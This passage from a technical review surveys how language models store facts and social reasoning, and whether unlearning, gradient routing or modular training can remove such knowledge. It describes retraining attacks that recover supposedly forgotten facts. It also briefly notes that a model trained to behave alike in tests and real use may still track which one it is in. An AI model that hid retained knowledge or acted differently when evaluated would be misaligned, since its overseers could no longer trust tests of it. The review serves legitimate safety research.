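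For factual recall, the model had to complete "France, whose capital," with "Paris". The researchers also ran it on the same phrase about Italy and saved the activations. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the French version but gave every connection outside the circuit its activations from the Italian one. They scored the result as

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) ÷ (full model − corrupted)

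where each term is the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome". If the full model scores 10, the corrupted one −10 and the circuit 7, faithfulness is 17 ÷ 20, or 85%. For each task, Hanna and colleagues estimated how much every connection mattered and added the most important ones until the circuit reached 85%.

They compared five tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five functional tasks, which use language to reason, recall facts or keep track of a situation. The circuits were small: subject-verb agreement used 0.7% of the model's connections on average, and remembering the colours of several objects used 3%. The circuit for recalling capitals was among the smaller ones, and the circuit for tracking which object is in which box was among the larger ones. This is some evidence, from a single method, that tracking objects is more spread out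 than recalling facts. However, the difference may partly reflect the choice of tasks, because capitals are unusually familiar facts and the object-tracking prompts contain much more information to process. The result may also bear on social reasoning, since tracking objects may be part of tracking beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that ablating theory-of-mind units affected both abilities.

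Most circuits overlapped little, with a typical pair sharing about 11% of their combined connections. The overlap was 43% between recalling a country's capital and the reverse task, naming the country for a given capital. But every circuit included every feed-forward layer, so facts and grammar pass through the same layers, though they may use different neurons within them. This is one reason why an engineer who knows which layer stores a fact still knows little about whether it can be removed cleanly.

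Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for tasks about the form of language did somewhat better on other tasks of that kind than on functional tasks, and functional circuits also did better on other functional tasks. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the two tasks about capitals were separate from both grammar and tracking objects. This suggests that recall differs from other abilities in more than the number of connections it needs. The researchers left out social reasoning because they considered language models too poor at it for the method to work well.

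### Tracing answers to training documents

Facts and reasoning might also differ in how a model learns them. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which training documents made a model more likely to give a particular answer. They tested two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion, on 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions.

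Retraining the models without each document would be impossibly expensive, so the researchers estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on the document, and H describes the curvature of the loss. Influence is high if learning from the document would move the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely. Dividing by the curvature in effect allows larger movements where the loss is flat. The researchers applied this method to a sample of 5 million documents.

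The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For maths questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though some of the missing answers were elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for maths often explained a method instead. For questions about the slope of a line, for example, they included formulas and code for calculating slopes. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents.

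These results fit the idea that facts are separate items and reasoning is a reusable procedure. They also fit the sheep example, in which the model kept the method but got the sum wrong. However, contrary to this idea, influence in the larger model was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for maths than for facts, perhaps because a model has to see a fact many times to memorize it. Ruis and colleagues note that this result might be noise.

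The study can't show whether the two kinds of knowledge use different weights, because whether documents are separate or similar doesn't determine whether they change the same weights. It also treats attention as fixed, and the only reasoning it covers is maths. Social reasoning might behave differently, since a model could learn from one document that winners feel happy and from another that people dislike having their parcels opened. A collection of such lessons would resemble facts more than it would the formula for a slope.

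### The missing comparison

None of the studies described here tested factual recall and social reasoning with the same ablations. Han and colleagues' four domains don't include recall, while Tsvilodub and colleagues and Jamaa and colleagues compared theory of mind with abilities such as pragmatics and maths. The studies by Merullo, Hanna and Fartale and their colleagues all include recall but don't directly test social reasoning. Wu and colleagues came closest, because they measured performance on factual subjects after changing weights selected for theory of mind. They didn't measure theory of mind after changing weights selected for factual knowledge.

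Researchers could draw much of the test material from existing work, since Hanna and colleagues' questions about France and Italy come in matched pairs, as do Han and colleagues' questions about how Ali feels. They could find the neurons and attention heads that one model uses to answer each kind of question, disable equal numbers for each kind, and measure the effect on both, as well as on unrelated abilities such as writing code. Salomone and colleagues' results suggest repeating this with different texts and measures. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest choosing facts and social situations that are about equally common in the training data, since otherwise an effect of frequency could be mistaken for a difference between factual knowledge and social reasoning.

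The researchers would also have to compare targets of similar breadth. The location of the Space Needle is a single fact, while social reasoning covers thousands of situations. It would be fairer to compare that fact with a single association, such as that winners feel happy, or to compare social reasoning with all of geography. The choice could decide the result, because Dai and colleagues found that facts about different relations share almost no neurons. Disabling the neurons for capitals might therefore barely affect questions about birthplaces. Han and colleagues' measure tests neurons from one task on another, so factual recall could score as low on it as social reasoning did, even if each fact were easy to remove.

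## Does aiming at a location make unlearning work better?

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. It usually involves further training, which many methods restrict to the weights that seem to store the knowledge, to avoid damaging everything else. Hase and colleagues found earlier that tracing a fact hardly helps in choosing where to edit it. Results from later unlearning experiments conflict on whether location matters, partly because the experiments use different tests of success.

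### How researchers train and score unlearning

The forget set contains questions whose answers the model should lose, and the retain set contains questions it should still answer correctly. One simple method, gradient difference, trains the model to minimize

loss on the retain set − λ × loss on the forget set

where λ sets how much forgetting counts. The loss on the forget set can grow without limit, so this training can ruin a model if it goes on too long. Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces the danger by pushing less hard as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. Another method, RMU, trains the model to produce meaningless activations on texts from the forget set. A localized version of any of these methods freezes all the weights outside a chosen region.

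According to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), an evaluation should establish whether the model has forgotten the knowledge, whether the model is still useful, and whether an attacker can extract the knowledge. A model may stop giving an answer that is still in its weights. To detect this, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a test in which an attacker retrains the model on some of the removed facts, then asks about the others. If the facts are independent, the retraining can't teach the others, so any that come back must still have been in the weights.

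Facts may often survive unlearning. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model ran. Disabling the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge, which suggests that aiming at the right location could help.

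### Looking a fact up and reading it out

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that location matters if one picks the right stage of recall, which they call fact lookup. This is the early stage that Geva and colleagues described, in which feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the residual stream. Methods such as causal tracing and attribution patching rank components by their effect on the output, so they often favour the later stage, where the model reads the answer out.

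Damage to the read-out should be easier to repair than damage to the lookup. Suppose a model can no longer name the sports of 64 athletes because its read-out doesn't work for them. Retraining on 32 of the athletes may repair the read-out, which would also restore the other 32 athletes' sports, because the model was still looking them up. If the model no longer looks up the sport of any of the 64, retraining on 32 of them gives it no information about the rest.

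Guo and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, so they targeted the feed-forward layers in that range. The table shows accuracy after they trained different sets of weights to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player.

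| Weights trained | Basketball players, original format | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Chosen at random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
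| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching looked completely successful until the researchers changed the question format. Training the lookup layers worked in both formats, but training all the weights worked nearly as well. The multiple-choice questions offered four sports, so guessing would give 25%. A score of 11% therefore suggests that the model had learned to avoid the correct sport, which the training had penalized.

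The advantage was larger when Guo and colleagues gave 16 or 64 athletes a new, false sport. On multiple-choice questions, the model gave the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often after lookup edits than after the others. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half these athletes. This recovered up to 63% of the lost information about the other half when causal tracing had chosen the weights, and about 20% when the edits were to the lookup layers. After the causal tracing edits, probes could also still decode the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

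However, an appendix reports that editing all the weights, or even random ones, was competitive with editing the lookup layers in the retraining test. The test shows most clearly that causal tracing picks a bad target, and is much weaker evidence that a good target works better than none.

CounterFact's answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn, so Guo and colleagues first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, and then looked for the feed-forward layers that most influence those components. Edits to these layers again carried over best to multiple-choice questions, and disturbed neighbouring facts slightly less than other edits did. Retraining recovered no more than 7% after any kind of edit, so it couldn't show which kind was the most durable.

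The lookup location is also very large, with 1.1 billion weights for one set of 16 CounterFact edits. These results therefore support aiming at a stage of recall, but they don't show that an engineer has to find where a particular fact is stored.

### When researchers know the right weights

Guo and colleagues had to infer where lookup happens. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by choosing the weights before the model learned the facts. They had first tested three existing localization methods on two models. Training a random 10% of the neurons' outgoing weights gave a better balance of forgetting and retention than training the 10% that any of the methods selected. Perhaps those methods had just picked the wrong weights, so Lee and colleagues set up a case in which they knew the right ones:

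1. They trained a model on the retain set, which was 90% of a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors.
2. They picked a random 10% of the neurons and taught the model the forget set, the other 400 questions, by changing only those neurons' outgoing weights.
3. They unlearned the forget set twice from the same starting point, once by changing only the weights from step 2 and once by changing only an equal number of other weights.

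They measured what the model remembered by how much of an answer it could complete unaided. A model that needs the first three words of a ten-word answer to supply the rest scores 0.7. They also blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions to compare retention at every degree of forgetting. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where a higher value means a better trade-off between forgetting and retention. WGA is a form of gradient ascent on the forget set, and DPO trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know".

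| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, right weights | Llama-3.1-8B, other weights | OLMo-2-7B, right weights | OLMo-2-7B, other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Training the weights that stored the forget set, rather than other weights, made no detectable difference to unlearning (every p-value was above 0.3). Lee and colleagues wondered whether this was because the methods train only on the final output, so they trained each feed-forward layer of Llama to reproduce the outputs it had before the model learned the forget set. Training other weights achieved this about as well as training the ones that stored the forget set.

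This resembles the earlier findings on editing, where a change in one layer could override a fact stored in another. But Lee and colleagues did not test whether the facts return after retraining. Their results show that changes in many places can make a model appear to forget equally well, so Guo and colleagues could still be right that some of those changes are easier to reverse. Lee and colleagues also caution that a normally trained model may store facts differently, because they allowed only a tenth of their model's neurons to learn the facts.

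Some work is more favourable to localization. In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani et al. (2025) report better trade-offs than earlier methods when they fine-tune only the parameters their own method identifies as critical.

### Scoring localization against the truth

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also chose the storage location in advance, but used it to score how accurately unlearning methods find the right weights. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, scattered through almost the whole network. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text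 could change any weight. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models memorized too little to be useful.

Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set. For each weight, the researchers measured how much unlearning had changed it and whether that change reversed the one made when the model learned the details. They used AUROC to score how well these measurements separated the forget groups' weights from the rest. A method that changes weights indiscriminately would score 0.5.

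They tested two localized methods, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, and SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO that may change any weight. For comparison, they added OracleGrad, which applies gradient difference only to the weights of the forget groups. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 7-billion-weight model. "Reproduced" is the share of answer tokens the model still predicted correctly.

| Method | AUROC | Forget set reproduced | Retain set reproduced | Probability of retained answers | Change in MMLU |
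|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | 1.5% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | 0.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | 100% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | 99.9% | −1.5 |

No existing method scored above 0.516 for any of the four kinds of personal detail in either model. OracleGrad, which is told which weights to change, scored about 0.91, as expected. MemFlex had no precision but made the model forget as thoroughly as OracleGrad did, although the model also lost nearly all its confidence in the answers it was supposed to keep. SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5.

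Boglioni and colleagues then retrained the models on details of people who weren't in either set, and asked for each forgotten detail up to 200 times. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as OracleGrad did, even though it had barely favoured the right weights. Precise aim may therefore help forgetting last, but it doesn't seem necessary.

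The comparison with OracleGrad also doesn't isolate the effect of location, because OracleGrad uses a different training objective as well as better information about location. Boglioni and colleagues didn't apply gradient difference to the whole model or to an equal number of wrong weights. Lee and colleagues included wrong weights as a control but didn't test whether the facts returned. A decisive experiment would plant facts in known weights, apply the same algorithm to the right and the wrong weights, and then retrain the model to see whether the facts return.

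The place where a fact is stored may not be the best place to intervene, even if it can be located perfectly. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted synthetic facts in known parts of Qwen2.5-7B, and their localization score identified the correct part with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used NPO to unlearn 36 targets, either by changing the model's own weights or by training a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights). The adapter worked better for 35 targets. Intervening where the fact was stored worked better for only 17, about what chance would predict. Adapters may just be easier to train, so this doesn't show that location is irrelevant within the original weights.

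Qian and colleagues also ranked weights by the predicted effect of the actual unlearning update, including its side effects. The weights they selected for NPO and SimNPO overlapped by only 14%, so the best weights to change seem to depend on the unlearning method as well as on what the model should forget.

### Changing the model instead of the target

These experiments all varied where or how the researchers unlearned. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead varied the model and kept the data and unlearning methods the same. The researchers trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia, then tried to make each one forget biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text.

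Selective gradient masking steers what a model learns from chosen texts into a reserved part of the network. The share of training that used it was 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on the model. Wybitul and colleagues averaged each text's activations in the final layer and measured how far the biology texts lay from the others. This distance grew with more masking, most of all between 40% and 60%.

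They then compared the harm to other subjects at the same level of forgetting, when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

- With WGA, the loss on other subjects rose about four times less in the most disentangled models than in the model trained normally.
- With RMU, the difference was also about fourfold, although RMU did little harm to any of the models. The model with 20% masking did better than its level of entanglement would predict.
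- With WDR, which trains on the retain set while moving the weights as far as possible from their old values, the harm was about 1.3 times less. The margins of error overlapped.

The researchers also tested subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, which the unlearning methods did nothing to protect. WGA also did about four times less damage to knowledge of these subjects in the disentangled models. The results for RMU showed no clear pattern.

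The unlearning methods used no information about where biology knowledge was stored or how the models' training differed. Unlearning was still easier in the disentangled models. This suggests that how a model organizes its knowledge can affect unlearning even when nobody knows where that knowledge is stored.

The results fit the idea that unlearning causes damage because subjects share weights, but they don't separate this effect from that of knowledge being spread across many weights. The masking reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, so it tends to pack biology into fewer weights as well as separate it from other subjects. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement. They also measured entanglement in the activations, and two subjects can have separate activations even if many of the same weights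 produce them.

In LACUNA, by contrast, the facts have a very large spread. The three forget groups together occupy a random 15% of the weights available for storage, yet OracleGrad removed their details with little harm to the rest. This is close to the invented ability C, which has a large spread and little sharing, although these weights had also been trained on ordinary text. The details the model had to keep were in other weights, which OracleGrad didn't touch. The two studies suggest that a large spread need not prevent clean removal, and that sharing makes removal do more harm to what the model should keep.

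### Unlearning social reasoning

There seem to be no published attempts to unlearn theory of mind, evaluation awareness or a model's wider knowledge of its own situation, and the studies described here include no attempt to unlearn user modelling. The difficulty of removing these abilities has therefore been inferred from ablations, probes and experiments on facts rather than measured.

The closest work is *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026). Developers often train models not to claim that they are conscious or have emotions, and the study tests whether suppressing such claims also harms theory of mind. It found that the two can be separated. This is mildly encouraging for selective removal, but the suppression targeted a tendency to attribute minds and was meant to preserve the ability to reason about people.

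Training against a behaviour may also leave the underlying ability in place. *An experiment on hidden cognition* points out that a model trained to behave the same way in different situations might still track which situation it is in. An engineer who trained a model to treat tests and real use alike would have to check its activations as well as its answers.

The usual forget and retain sets would also need changes. The forget set for facts can be a list of questions and answers, but for theory of mind, a list of false-belief questions might only teach the model to fail at questions of that kind, for example by always saying where the marble really is. The retain set would need stories that are just as complicated but don't depend on anyone's beliefs, such as stories about objects that move while nobody is present. Otherwise the training might damage the model's ability to follow a text,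 as Wu and colleagues' changes to sensitive weights did.

The retraining test is even harder to adapt, because it depends on the forgotten items being independent. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player to golf, retraining on half the players restored the correct answer for all the others, no matter which weights they had edited. The model only had to learn that the players in the forget set play basketball. Similarly, a model that had truly lost theory of mind might learn a general rule from half the false-belief questions and apply it to the rest.

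A fairer test would compare how quickly the unlearned model relearns the ability with how quickly a model that never had it learns it. Such a reference model is feasible for biology, and Wybitul and colleagues used one trained without the biology articles to decide when to stop unlearning. For social reasoning, researchers would need a capable model trained on text that reveals very little about what people think and want.

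## Can training confine a kind of knowledge to one removable part?

Unlearning starts from a finished model, after training has determined where knowledge is stored. A developer could instead choose during training which weights may learn a subject, then delete those weights afterwards. Boglioni and colleagues controlled storage in this way to score unlearning methods, but the same approach could also be used to remove knowledge without anyone having to find where it is stored.

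Developers can instead filter the subject out of the training text, but this depends on accurate labels. If the filter misses some biology articles, the model learns from them, and if it discards too much, the model loses useful knowledge. Reserving weights for the subject may work better when labels are imperfect. It also yields two models from one training run, because the developer can delete the reserved weights from one copy and keep them in another for trusted users.

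### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the model's error to calculate a gradient for every weight, so any text can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these gradients, depending on the text. The model still uses the whole network to make its predictions. For a part v of the network, the modified gradient is

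gradient(v) = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ × gradient(u) × ∂u/∂v

where the sum covers the parts u that v feeds into directly. The developer chooses the α values for each text. Setting them all to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks that connection. If v feeds into two parts that would contribute 3 and 5 to its gradient, the gradient is normally 8, but it falls to 3 when the developer blocks the second connection.

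Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 303 million weights. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 for every coordinate of the residual stream except one. After training, "California" was the token most closely aligned with that coordinate. "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also ranked near the top, although the researchers had not blocked any gradients for those tokens. Adding a number to this coordinate made the model write about California.

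Related material collects in the reserved place even when nobody has labelled it, an effect the researchers call *absorption*. They tested whether this helps remove knowledge from a small model trained on children's stories, where the target was any story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland. They added extra neurons, directed learning from the target stories into them, deleted them after training, and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the target stories had labels, this removed the topic better than any other method they tried, including filtering.

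### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed the version that Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary how entangled their models were. Before training, the developer reserves some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer. Each text then gets one of three treatments.

| Text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights the text can change |
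|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as another topic | Off | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | On | All weights |

For labelled text on the target topic, the algorithm calculates all the gradients, then sets those of the unreserved weights to zero before updating the model. For some other text, it switches the reserved weights off, which trains the rest of the network to work without them. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

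Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradients of activations. This also alters the gradients of weights further back, and it still lets some of the target text change weights outside the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues blocked only the updates to the weights. In their tests, this removed more of the target knowledge and did less harm to everything else.

Unlabelled text on the target topic could teach any weight, but it mostly changes the reserved ones. The arithmetic of training suggests why. In a simplified picture, a text changes the outgoing weights of neuron i by

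change = −η × aᵢ × g

where η is the learning rate, aᵢ is the neuron's activation, and g is the gradient at the layer's output. Suppose labelled articles have taught a reserved neuron to respond to text about cells. On an unlabelled article about cells, its activation is 3, while an ordinary neuron's is 0.5. The reserved neuron's outgoing weights then change six times as much. And the better the reserved weights predict biology, the less error remains for the other weights to correct.

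Shilov and colleagues looked for this drift in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. Without masking, they measured the size of the gradients relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text produced its largest relative gradients in the reserved weights, and English text in the others. But the unreserved weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so size alone can't explain why those weights learned so little Spanish. The researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients matters too.

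They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the unreserved weights. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

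### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's classifier assigned each article one topic. These labels are imperfect because an article about medicine or chemistry may contain a lot of biology.

The researchers compared masking with two filters. The weak filter discarded only the biology articles, while the strict one also discarded articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Its knowledge of the related subjects was between that of the two filtered models. It had therefore learned some medicine and chemistry from articles that the strict filter discarded, but less biology from them than the weakly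 filtered model had.

Masking made the model slightly worse at predicting text on general subjects than a model trained on everything. Shilov and colleagues estimated that the loss was equivalent to about 5% or 6% of the training computation. The filtered models did slightly better on general subjects because they trained on other articles in place of those on biology.

The researchers then retrained each model on an even mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model that had nothing removed. One of the retrained models had been unlearned with RMU, the method that scrambles activations.

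| Removal method | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model relearned biology about as slowly as models that had never read the biology articles, which is good evidence that the deletion removed the knowledge. It also relearned biology slightly more slowly than the weakly filtered model, but this is weaker evidence, because a model that is slightly worse at everything may also learn more slowly. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance, the two relearned biology at the same rate in the later stages.

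These results concern how well small models predict text. Shilov and colleagues did not test whether the models could answer biology questions, and they expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights. The researchers added a small module to the feed-forward layers for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module, and in these experiments it also trained the shared weights about half the time. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as leaving its subject out of the training data, and the developer could keep or delete the modules in any combination. With both methods, the gap between models with and without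 a subject widened as the models grew.

### A model with a social expert

Biology and virology are subjects. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, tried to give skills their own parts of a model, with separate experts for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They started from small pretrained models, including Llama-3.2-1B, and made four copies of every layer, attention included. At each layer, a router sends each token to one of the four. Training then had three stages:

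1. The researchers collected 3,055 worked answers to questions, about a third of them from social datasets on subjects such as irony, emotions and false beliefs. GPT-4o labelled each sentence of the answers with the expert it suited best, and that sentence trained only that expert.
2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same answers, so that it learned which expert to choose.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples, with no labels and no restriction on what each expert could learn.

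After the third stage, the router still sent text about emotions mainly to the social expert and mathematics mainly to the logic expert.

Removing the language expert ruined performance on almost every benchmark, often reducing it to the level of guessing. Removing the logic expert caused large losses on two maths benchmarks. Removing the social expert slightly improved maths scores. On GSM8K, a set of word problems, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 39.0% in the Llama version and from 45.5% to 47.6% in a version based on OLMo-2-1B. The social expert was evidently unnecessary for arithmetic and may have interfered with it.

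The effect on social tasks was much less clear. AlKhamissi and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the questions in MMLU and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, into groups that matched the experts. MMLU's social group was sociology, public relations and moral disputes. BBH's included sarcasm, but also film recommendations and a puzzle about who is lying. Psychology and moral scenarios went into the world-knowledge group. Removing the world expert also significantly lowered scores on BBH's social group. In the OLMo version, the pattern across all these groups was weaker still.

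According to the project page for the published version, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), removing an expert causes substantial losses in its own domain. The evidence is strong for logic and weak for social reasoning. The ablation results cover maths, MMLU and BBH, and none of the question groups tests false beliefs directly. The researchers did test their intact models on ToMi, a set of stories about moved objects. The Llama version scored 59.2%, compared with 55.8% for the same model trained without experts, but there are no ToMi ablation results to show whether the social expert was responsible for that score.

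Another test failed to link the social expert to false beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the localizers from their earlier work on language models. The language localizer picked out units in the language expert, and the one based on hard arithmetic picked out units mainly in the logic expert, but the theory-of-mind localizer did not pick out the social expert. They attribute this to the small number of stories it uses. The social expert may also have specialized in emotional or conversational text, with no special role in working out what people believe.

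### The ability or its preferred route

The researchers' online demonstration, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoner (MiCRo) Expert Routing Visualizer*, explains that when someone disables an expert, the remaining experts take over its tokens. Each expert began as a copy of a complete pretrained layer, including whatever that layer contributed to social reasoning. The first stage of training gave each expert a speciality but did nothing to remove its other abilities. In the third stage, any expert could learn more social reasoning from the tokens it received.

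Deleting the social expert may therefore remove only the model's usual way of reaching an answer. Selective gradient masking is more likely to remove the ability itself, because it starts with untrained weights and controls what they learn until training ends. The two can't be compared directly on this point, because only the biology experiment included retraining.

A removable part may also need its own attention heads. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried a design with fewer weights, in which the experts had separate feed-forward layers but shared attention heads. The intended specialization appeared in the Llama model with 1 billion weights but not in the one with 3 billion, and they report the same problem in other models above about 1.5 billion. Belief tracking relies heavily on attention, so a module made only of feed-forward neurons, like those of Roland and colleagues, might leave much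 of that ability in the shared weights.

### Labelling social text

To confine social reasoning as Shilov and colleagues confined biology, a developer would have to decide which text teaches it. Topic labels would be a poor guide. Novels and advice columns are easy to identify as social, but making sense of product reviews, court reports and bug reports also requires recognizing what people want or have misunderstood.

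Labelling individual sentences is more precise, but a sentence can require several skills at once. EPFL, the Swiss university where AlKhamissi works, gives the example of Emma, who wants to split a 60-franc dinner bill among three friends and knows that Jake has lost his job and is too proud to say he is struggling. The router sends the numbers to the logic expert and the words about Jake to the social one. If the story continued with "Emma put down 40 francs," the number would look like arithmetic, but to predict it the model would have to infer that Emma is quietly paying Jake's share. Labelling words by topic would therefore assign the number to the wrong expert.

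It would be better to label each token by the skill needed to predict it. One could compare a model that can reason about people with an otherwise equal model that can't, and mark the tokens that only the first predicts well. But nobody has the second model, and creating it is the goal of the training.

The amount of labeled text is also a problem. Biology was a small part of the Wikipedia text, so the rest of the network lost little by not learning from it. If half of a training set carried a social label, the unreserved weights would learn nothing from that half, not even its grammar or facts. The developer could let the unreserved weights learn from some of it, as Roland and colleagues do, but those weights would then learn some social reasoning too.

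Absorption might reduce the need for labels. A developer could label only the clearest cases, such as passages about false beliefs, and hope that the rest of social reasoning collects in the same weights. But routing "California" also drew in Oregon and Texas, and nobody chose how far the effect would spread. Routing belief could also draw in the handling of fiction and hypotheticals, which Steele and colleagues found to be closely related in the models they studied.

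The unreserved weights may still learn whatever the unlabelled and non-social text requires. This is especially likely for text that the model reads with the reserved weights switched off, since it must then predict that text without them. Roland and colleagues' experiments with children's stories show how much a model can learn about one topic from others. A model that had never read a story from the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does after 65% of its training. Deleting the reserved module lowered the figure only to 61%. Stories about deadlines share most of their language and plot with other stories, and reasoning about people is likely to be shared at least as widely.

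The engineer who wants a chip-design model could label technical text instead of social text, since circuit descriptions, code and mathematics are easier to identify. Technical text would train the main part of the model with the reserved weights switched off. All other text would train only a large reserved part, which the engineer would later delete. This would avoid having to define social reasoning, but the remaining model would differ little from one trained on technical text alone. It would lack the general knowledge that makes a large model useful, and would still learn something about people from manuals written for human readers.
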